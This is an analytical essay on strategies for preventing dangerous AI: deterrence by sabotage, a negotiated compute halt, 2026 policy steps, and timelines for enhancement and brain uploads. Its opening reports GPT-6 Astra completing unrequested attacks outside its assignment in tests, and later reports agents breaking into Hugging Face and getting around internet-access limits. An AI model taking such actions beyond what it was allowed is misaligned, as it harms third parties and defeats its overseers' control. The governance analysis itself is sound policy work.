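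In September, the institute reported on an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful released model. According to The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests were switched off.

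These results fit Yudkowsky's claim fairly well. The systems with the most relevant ability were not safe to leave unsupervised. If Astra did ten such jobs, each with the same independent 29.2% risk, it would have only about a 3% chance of staying within its assignment every time. For GPT-5.6 Sol the chance would be about 52%. Real jobs could differ a lot from the tests, but an AI that attacks the wrong country's computers while enforcing a ban could start a war.

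The comparison between the models is harder to interpret because the figures count completed attacks. Astra's figure could be higher because it was more likely to leave its assignment, better at attacking once it had, or both. If the difference is mostly due to skill, the older model may have been just as unreliable but less dangerous.

The tests also do not show that hacking ability requires a general model. General models may be ahead partly because companies have spent far more on them than on specialized ones. But someone who attacks an unfamiliar network has to work out what its parts do and how its owners use them, and broad knowledge helps with both. Stuxnet, a narrow program, avoided this difficulty because people had studied its target first.

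Bensinger's restricted reasoner, an AI kept from thinking about certain subjects, remains untested. The institute's testers limited Astra's assignment but left it with all its general knowledge. Astra's behaviour is evidence against relying on instructions to keep a powerful general model within bounds. It is much weaker evidence against a system that never learned about anything outside its subject, though nobody has shown that such a system could stop a competing AI project.

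## Stopping other projects by force or by agreement

Someone would still have to decide when to use an AI that could find and disable secret projects, and other governments might treat that decision as an attack. One laboratory or state could act alone to stop the other projects. Rival states could deter each other from going ahead by threatening sabotage, or they could agree to stop and let inspectors check that everyone has.

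| Approach | Who acts | Who consents | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | One laboratory or state | Nobody else | Rivals retaliate or race faster, or the actor loses control of its own AI |
| Deterrence | Each state against the others | States may tolerate the threats without signing anything | Sabotage grows into war, or a hidden project succeeds |
| Agreement | Governments, through inspectors and courts | The states that sign, but not those that refuse | Members cheat or leave, and the race resumes |

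### One actor imposing its will

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argued that a laboratory planning to shut down everyone else's AI projects does harm before it has built anything, because other laboratories and governments will see the plan as a threat. They then have reasons to hide their work, hurry, and perhaps prepare the same action themselves.

Suppose two laboratories each expect to build a powerful AI in three years and then test it for two more. If each learns that the first to finish will shut the other down, each can try to get ahead by skipping the tests. If both do so, they both finish after three years, with neither ahead and both AIs untested.

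Critch accepts that his alternative, sharing the task among many institutions, would take more coordination. One of his examples in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", in which defences throughout society contain dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky thinks even the immune system in this example would require steps far outside what is politically acceptable, according to a commenter's paraphrase under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. If he is right, sharing the work among institutions does not avoid the need for drastic action.

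Supporters of acting alone can also reply that agreement may come too late. If a dangerous AI is a year away and a treaty would take five, waiting means accepting the danger. However, a laboratory with an AI strong enough to stop every rival could show it to governments, which might then act much faster and with legal authority. Persuading governments also takes time, so the case for acting alone is strongest when the laboratory has only a short lead, which is also when it has had the least time to make its own AI safe.

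### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten each other's projects whether or not anyone recommends it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that a state with the only superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the AI peacefully. They would also suffer if it lost control of the AI. They would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, and the three authors hope to turn this danger into a stable standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It would work roughly as follows:

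1. Each state watches its rivals' AI projects, at first by spying and later, if possible, through inspections.
2. It makes known which activities it would treat as a threat to its survival. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs design the next generation without human help.
3. If a rival begins such a project, the state responds with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run. If that fails, it moves on to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.
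4. Because each state expects this response, it concludes that a bid for superintelligence would fail and does not make one.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack afterwards, while MAIM threatens to ruin a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that a state therefore doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't have to know who sabotaged its project, since the prospect of losing it is a deterrent either way.

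The threat requires states to see what their rivals are doing. A satellite photograph of a data centre won't show whether the AIs inside are assisting human researchers or have replaced them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two errors: a state could miss an advance that lets its rival dominate, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it. Making states quicker to respond makes the first error less likely but the second more likely.

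Critics also doubt that anyone can draw a clear line for when an attack is justified. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to justify an attack, as Wildeford and Delaney explain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that automated research is a very late place to draw the line, because the final stage might go too fast for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have that stage lasting months or years. They also argue that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, but no rival has taken down the country's power grid.

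Inspections would make the line easier to monitor, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to violations it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. It could threaten other targets instead, such as ordinary data centres, but that would be much more like blackmail.

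Even well-aimed sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI, and the chips in a national AI effort might be in many places and of several types. In the war games MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued more slowly. A delay might still be useful if researchers used the extra time to make AI safer.

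Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not have to stop a determined state to be useful. The state would have to pay for defences with money it could have spent on research. It might choose less dangerous methods to avoid an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings and refused to negotiate, other governments would know more about its intentions.

Hendrycks and Khoja are less convincing on escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might judge that sabotaging an American project was too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. This is partly true, since frightened states might attack even without a doctrine. But a doctrine that makes sabotage seem normal could also cause attacks that would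 not otherwise happen. The danger would grow as companies improved their security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage stopped working, states could threaten only missile attacks.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to explain why fear of disaster may deter states less in an AGI race than in a nuclear standoff. Let $V$ be the value of winning, $\pi$ the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, $D$ the damage if it doesn't, and $I$ the cost of striking. The attacker gains on average only if

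$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If $\pi$ is one half and $I$ is 1, the prize has to be worth more than 102 when $D$ is 100, and more than 1,002 when $D$ is 1,000, so greater destruction makes attacking less attractive. In the paper's model of the AGI race, by contrast, $D$ does not affect a state's decision, however large it is, because a state that waits is no safer from an AI disaster, which its rival may cause anyway.

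MAIM is meant to change that assumption by letting the state that waits prevent the disaster through sabotage. It works only to the extent that the sabotage does. If sabotage merely delays a project, waiting is still dangerous, and the state is again tempted not to wait.

Two RAND proposals are meant to make attacks less tempting instead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become resilient enough to discourage AI-fuelled conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. A state that expects to survive its rival's lead has less reason to start a war over it. But such resilience doesn't stop the rival from building an AI that nobody can control.

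### A negotiated halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop dangerous AI development. Members would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using today's safe AI applications. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a similar moratorium.

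The MIRI proposal would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility. The two limits support each other. If each chip manages 40% of its top speed of about $10^{15}$ operations per second, a hidden cluster of 16 would reach the training limit only after

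$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about five years. A thousand hidden chips could do it in a month, so inspectors have to keep track of where the chips are.

Much of this is ordinary regulation and doesn't need AI. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new ones as they leave and record each buyer. Governments could require owners to declare the chips they already have, and punish those who don't. A chip could help confirm its location by answering coded messages from a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres of the server.

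Narrow AI would help more with identifying what the chips are doing. Chips used to train a large model together exchange data constantly, while chips used to answer users' questions exchange much less. A program could learn to recognize these patterns and compare them with what the owner has declared. It might also be designed to report to foreign inspectors only whether the site is following the rules, which would protect military and commercial secrets. People would still have to investigate its alarms.

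The ban on research depends mainly on people and law. Governments could protect employees who report violations, interview researchers and close forbidden programmes. But a researcher may need only a small computer to test a new idea, and a limit on chips alone would become less effective over time. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold every year, as in the image-recognition study that Aguirre cites, training that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take about $10^{20}$ in ten years. One H100 could then do it in three days. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but that progress in AI could make it less effective.

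The halt would last until AI development could proceed without the risks that led to it, but the proposal offers no easy test of when that would be. The risks include extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability, and misuse by malicious people. A convincing solution to the alignment problem would remove only the first, so members might agree that someone could build a safe superintelligence and still disagree about who should be allowed to own it.

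An agreement would also have to deal with states that refuse to sign. In a 2023 article for Time, Yudkowsky wrote that members of such an agreement should be willing to destroy an outlaw data centre by airstrike. An agreement may therefore also end in force, but unlike when a state acts alone, many governments would have accepted the rule beforehand, and the data centre's operators would have had a clear way to comply.

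The halt and MAIM are more alike than the dispute between their supporters suggests. In its critique of MAIM, MIRI recommends drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where crossing it is easier to see. Hendrycks and Khoja also want inspections, but they think rivals will accept them only under threat of sabotage. Both sides would have inspectors count chips, and they disagree mostly about whether a treaty can come before threats of sabotage.

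Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not yet exist. MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore recommends that governments first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere. A government not ready for a halt could still support this, because it would make a later halt much quicker.

### What governments and companies had done by November 2026

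Companies were the first to pause work, after their own systems had caused trouble. In July 2026, a large number of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards.

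Also in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company promised to slow down if the other did not.

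On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to controls to keep their models from hacking, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord also does not limit how powerful a model the companies may build.

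Legal duties may follow. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the force is considering whether AI developers should have to report serious incidents. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several companies under existing consumer law, which already binds them. Mandatory incident reports would help governments learn about dangerous projects but would not require developers to stop them.

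The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A warning channel would be useful under any of the three approaches, because a government that could ask about a suspicious event would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

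Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account, in which Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. If both countries keep to Bessent's version, neither could let an AI nanny attack foreign data centres on its own, but either could still build one that needed human approval to attack.

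A halt seems no nearer. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips came the same day.

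| Step | What it asks for | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | Each company stops some of its own training or testing | No |
| White House accord | Controls, audits and review by company boards | No |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Talks, and warnings about serious incidents | No treaty announced |
| Human control of military AI | People take part in military decisions | No treaty announced |
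| American chip rule | Sellers restrict China's access to advanced chips | Yes, under American law |

The chip rule is the only step in the table that legally restricts a rival's AI development, and one country imposed it on another. The steps that both countries accepted do not limit what either can build. This supports the worry that an agreement may come too late, though the two governments have created a forum for discussing one.

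### Whether the power to stop AI could become permanent

Nick Bostrom gave a general argument for strong preventive powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if people could make nuclear weapons at home from ordinary materials. If only one person in 100 million wanted to use such a weapon, about 80 people alive today would want to, and the police would have to stop every one of them.

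Bostrom concludes that a world in this position could protect itself only by greatly improving preventive policing, global governance or both. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers alert human officials to suspicious behaviour. He presents this as a possibility to weigh, and recognizes that a government could use it to oppress people.

How much of the argument applies to AGI depends on how many chips are needed to build it. As long as it takes thousands of advanced chips, inspectors can watch data centres and leave almost everyone else alone. If one chip became enough, they would have to watch everyone who owned a computer. A halt that begins early and slows research can therefore be much less intrusive than one that begins late, and it may stay that way for longer.

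The economist Bryan Caplan warned in 2008 that world government could make tyranny last. Past totalitarian states weakened partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries elsewhere, and a world government would have no such neighbours. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. The figure is only his guess, but it is a reason not to treat a powerful global police force as a safe choice. Nobody knows whether Bostrom's urn contains a black ball that only such a force could stop, but the surveillance would take away people's privacy from the first day.

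Acting alone carries the greatest danger of permanent rule, because an actor that can shut down every AI project in the world can probably defeat other opposition too. Deterrence carries the least, since it works only while several states are strong enough to threaten each other. An agreement between the United States and China would fall in between. Each could resist if the other tried to take over, but together they could keep every other country from catching up, long after the danger that led to the agreement had passed.

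Members could guard against this by making the halt expire unless they renewed it. With five-year terms, a 30-year halt would need five renewals. If each had a 90% chance of passing, the halt would have only a 59% chance of lasting that long. Making the agreement harder to leave would improve those odds, but it would also make it harder to end a halt that had become a means of staying in power. Separating the powers might have fewer drawbacks. Inspectors could have the right to count chips and close illegal sites but no control over the most powerful AI systems still in use, and courts outside the inspectorate could hear appeals.

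## How the order of arrival changes the risk

Enhanced humans and uploads can help make AGI safe only if they exist before AGI does. A method that would work perfectly in 2070 gives no protection against an AGI built in 2030, unless governments hold that AGI back for forty years. So even if enhancement or uploading is safer than AGI, it may not be worth much effort if it would arrive too late.

### The dates side by side

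Some of the earliest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August.

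In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The main evidence came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%.

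A superhuman AI researcher might be good only at AI research, so it need not be an AGI. The group's next milestone, AI that can do all white-collar work better than top experts, is much closer to AGI. The group puts the chance of reaching that milestone before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. The blog post *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that such forecasts rely on tidy test tasks. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of real tasks that its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

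In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for a general one, which must also pass a robotics test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a Forecasting Research Institute survey from spring 2026, gives much later dates. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters with excellent records.

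*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, shows how much forecasts depend on definitions. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

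Estimates of when uploading will arrive are later and vaguer. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) showed a median estimate of 2073 for the first full emulation of a human brain.

| What arrives | Whose estimate | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method |
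| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | Metaculus | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| AGI that outperforms most professionals | Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 | 2047 among superforecasters |
| First generic human emulation | Schons | Late 2040s | Perhaps 20 to 50 years later |
| First full human emulation | Metaculus | 2073 | 2042 to 2207 |
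| Researcher from an embryo selected in 2026 | Time needed to grow up and train | About 2052 | Little room to go faster |
| Researcher from repeated embryo selection | First birth from lab-grown eggs or sperm in 2033, plus development and growing up | 2060s | Later if the laboratory steps prove difficult |

A child conceived today will be three years old when general AI arrives if the Metaculus date is right, or about 23 and close to starting research if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right. Intelligence amplification (IA) looks hopeless on the first forecast and only slightly late on the second, so much of the disagreement about IA may be about AGI timelines. Uploading looks late on nearly every forecast.

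A long halt would change this. Traders on a tiny play-money market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, gave a 38% chance of an upload. A commenter who has published on emulation had become much more pessimistic about it. If a halt has a 5% chance of ending each year, it has a 28% chance of lasting the 25 years that an enhanced child needs, and a 10% chance of lasting the 45 or so years until the Metaculus date for emulation.

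### One dangerous transition or two

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asked whether it would be good for uploads to arrive before designed AI. His main worry was that humanity could then have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to AI. If an aligned superintelligence comes first, it can manage the arrival of uploads, but ordinary uploads don't have the power to manage the arrival of AI.

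*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists the supposed advantages of uploads along with Bostrom's doubts. People understand human minds better than they understand an unfamiliar machine, but they would understand an altered upload much less well. Uploads might inherit human values, but a copy could earn money before it was accurate enough to be kind. The change might also be slower and easier to control. Bostrom was unsure of this, and a slower change would give more groups time to build uploads and compete.

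The transition to AI could still be safer if uploading came first. The AI's supervisors would be fast, numerous uploads, who would be closer to it in ability than biological humans are. The first group to develop uploading might also have a long enough lead to build AI without hurrying.

Salamon described how uploads could reduce the later risk from AI. Psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could choose whom to copy and design institutions that give the copies good incentives. Copies running at high speed could monitor an AI that thinks too fast for biological humans. Uploads would also provide more careful thought per unit of computing power, which favours developing a theory of AI over running huge experiments to see what works.

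These benefits depend on uploads having the time and the wish to be careful. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected a sharp transition to a world dominated by uploads. Uploads competing for wages might build AI as carelessly as companies do today, and do it faster. If a single group of copies were in charge, it could avoid this competition, but it would be the kind of superorganism Shulman warned about.

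Bostrom concluded that developing uploading before AI probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear. He thought promoting uploading made more sense for people who doubt that present humans can learn to control AI, worry less about neuromorphic AI and competition, and expect uploads and AI to arrive at about the same time. Efforts to speed up uploading might reverse the order if the two are close, but ordinary efforts would not do so now that AGI forecasts cluster around 2030 and emulation forecasts are decades later.

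### What the attempt has to gain

Let $a$ be the risk of disaster if AI comes now, $u$ the risk from uploads, and $b$ the risk from AI that people build after surviving the uploads. Two transitions are better than one only if

$$(1-u)(1-b) > 1-a.$$

If $a$ is 0.4 and $u$ is 0.15, then $b$ must be below about 0.29. Uploads would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than a quarter just to make up for the risk they bring.

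This assumes that uploads arrive in time. Let $d$ be the chance that people hold AGI off long enough for the attempt to succeed, and let $c$ be the amount by which the attempt raises the risk from AI if they do not. The increase might come from researchers who leave AI safety to work on uploading, or from discoveries about the brain that bring AGI forward. The attempt is worthwhile only if

$$d(1-u)(1-b) + (1-d)(1-a-c) > 1-a,$$

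which means that

$$c < \frac{d}{1-d}\,\big[(1-u)(1-b)-(1-a)\big].$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.15. Successful uploading raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 72%, but the attempt succeeds only one time in ten. It is worthwhile only if $c$ is below about 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure any of the five quantities. The table gives the highest acceptable $c$, in percentage points, for other values of $b$ and $d$.

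| Risk from later AI ($b$) | $d$ = 1% | $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 2.3 | 20.8 |
| 15% | 0.1 | 1.4 | 12.3 |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 30% | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

The chance of holding AGI off, $d$, matters most for deciding how much harm, $c$, an attempt can do and still be worthwhile. Raising $d$ from 1% to 10% makes the acceptable $c$ eleven times as large, whatever the other numbers are. But if the two transitions together are more dangerous than AI now, no value of $d$ makes an attempt worthwhile. With $u$ and $b$ both at 15%, the combined risk of the two transitions is about 28%, so an attempt isn't worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk from AI now below that. Someone who puts it at 80% can accept a $c$ of almost 6 points when $d$ is 10%. People who agree about everything to do with uploads can therefore still disagree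 about whether to pursue them, because they disagree about the risk from AI now.

Small research programmes look better by this measure than large ones. The 2026 memo on emulation estimated that spending \$100 million on uploading would bring AGI forward by only about a day. If bringing it forward by a year added 2 percentage points of risk, a day would add about 0.005 points. Such a programme would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of uploads arriving in time by one in 2,000. A programme that hired away many of the best safety researchers could do far more harm.

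The formula may also attribute to uploading some of the benefit that comes from the delay. If governments delayed AGI for 45 years, ordinary researchers would also work on safety during that time. Suppose they reduced the risk from AI from 40% to 25% without help from uploads. The delay alone would then give a 75% chance of a good outcome, compared with 72% if uploads were added. Uploads would still be worth having if they brought the later risk from AI below about 12%, but they would have to improve on decades of human safety work rather than on today's AI.

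Waiting is also risky. Bostrom distinguished state risks, which people face for as long as they stay in a situation, from step risks, which they face once, when they make a change. He thought the state risk of not having advanced AI was low compared with the step risk of building it. If other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending civilization each year, waiting 45 years adds a risk of about 4.4%, which would cancel roughly a quarter of the gain from uploading in the example.

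Kenzi Amodei, whose views the reading group also summarized, suspected that these other risks were larger than Bostrom thought. Nobody has seen signs of alien civilizations spreading through space, so something may usually stop them. Hostile AIs are probably not the cause, since an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilization that did. That leaves other disasters, perhaps ones that come before advanced AI. The argument is weak if the difficult step was the origin of life, which we have already passed.

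The same formula applies to enhanced humans, with $u$ as the risk from enhancement. Enhancement has some advantages over uploading because it needs a shorter delay and would arrive gradually. If $d$ is 28%, $u$ is 5% and $b$ is 25%, the attempt can tolerate a $c$ of about 4 points, three times as much as in the uploading example, even though the later AI is more dangerous. But $c$ could also be larger if people used IA to speed up every kind of AI research.

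### Using present AI to speed up the alternatives

Today's AI might shorten the delay if it can help with genetics and neuroscience. In *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, Kokotajlo (2020) suggested that narrow research tools could speed up other technologies before AGI, and he listed human genetic enhancement among the possible changes.

AI has already helped a great deal with connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring. Even with Google's PATHFINDER, correcting the map of a human brain would take nearly two million people working for a year. A second eightyfold improvement would reduce that to about 23,000 people, which a very large project could employ. But better software would not make the microscopes scan faster or supply the missing recordings of living neurons.

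In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense classified 89% of 71 million possible single-letter DNA changes that alter human proteins as either probably harmful or probably harmless. Its AlphaGenome, from 2025, predicts how DNA changes affect gene activity. This is closer to what enhancement needs, because most of the variants linked to intelligence lie outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins. Both programs could help gene editors choose changes and avoid damage. Better polygenic scores mainly require DNA from more people who have taken good intelligence tests, and no program can replace that data.

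AI also can't make children grow up faster. If it made repeated embryo selection safe in 2027, the laboratory work would still take five years, so the first children would be born around 2033 and turn 25 in about 2058. That would save less than a decade. AI could help more with methods that work on adults, because the main obstacle there is that nobody knows how to raise an adult's intelligence very much.

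An AI-assisted route to uploading still avoids AGI if people do the general thinking. They do when the AI is a program that can only do tracing. Current language models can also write analysis software and suggest experiments while neuroscientists direct the work, and a halt could permit this if it froze AI at roughly its current level. But if uploading requires a superhuman AI to work out how brains function, it is no longer an alternative to AGI, because people will have taken most of the risk of AGI before anyone is uploaded.

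Uploading might take too long even after AGI arrives. Metaculus forecasters gave it only a 4.5% chance of happening within five years after AGI. They also expected about 28 months between a weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one, with a range from 8 months to almost 10 years. The questions may define AGI differently, but together the forecasts suggest that superintelligence will come well before uploads.

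Faster research on brain emulation can also advance AGI. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on Bostrom's book, quotes his view that AI would probably come before emulation even if emulation research went quickly, because that research could lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows from the brain's design.

Enhanced researchers would speed up both AI development and safety work, but Kokotajlo suggested that genetic enhancement might help projects that depend on genius more than those that depend on money or experience. Today's leading AI projects need enormous amounts of money for chips, while some safety problems may depend more on a few people having the right idea. If so, enhancement would speed up safety work more than AGI development.

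### The wish for uploads in 2009 and the odds now

Salamon reported a 2009 poll in which most participants thought it would be safer if uploads came before AGI. People remembered similar views from the workshops held after the Singularity Summits. One recalled that everyone wished uploads could come first. Another recalled that nearly everyone did, and that the only exceptions were people trying to build AGI without working on Friendliness.

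They were stating which order they preferred, not predicting it or recommending that anyone fund uploading. Several of them feared that the neuroscience needed for uploads would produce neuromorphic AI first. Others thought safety theory or advance planning might be a better use of additional funding, even if uploads were the best outcome. Many of those present were already worried about AI.

The worry was much the same ten years later. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a 2019 workshop that Randal Koene opened with a scenario in which an AI suddenly passes a threshold and then improves beyond human understanding or control.

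By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave uploading a 0.5% chance of arriving before AGI, half of what they had given it a year earlier. They were estimating how likely uploads are to come first, whereas the 2009 workshop, a different group of people, voted on whether they wanted uploads to come first. The forecast therefore doesn't show that people have stopped wanting this. Someone could have voted with the workshop for uploads and think today that AGI will arrive first, without having changed their mind about safety.

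The proposals have changed more clearly. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Neither proposal depends on uploads. Some opponents of AGI would not trust uploads even if they arrived in time, because even a kind person running at superhuman speed for millions of subjective years might destroy the world by accident.

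Supporters of uploading have answered that a pause is the best reason to start now. The field is still very small, and a short or fragile pause might not leave enough time to build it up and then do the research. If training enough scientists and building the equipment took ten years, a 25-year pause would leave only fifteen for scanning and modelling.
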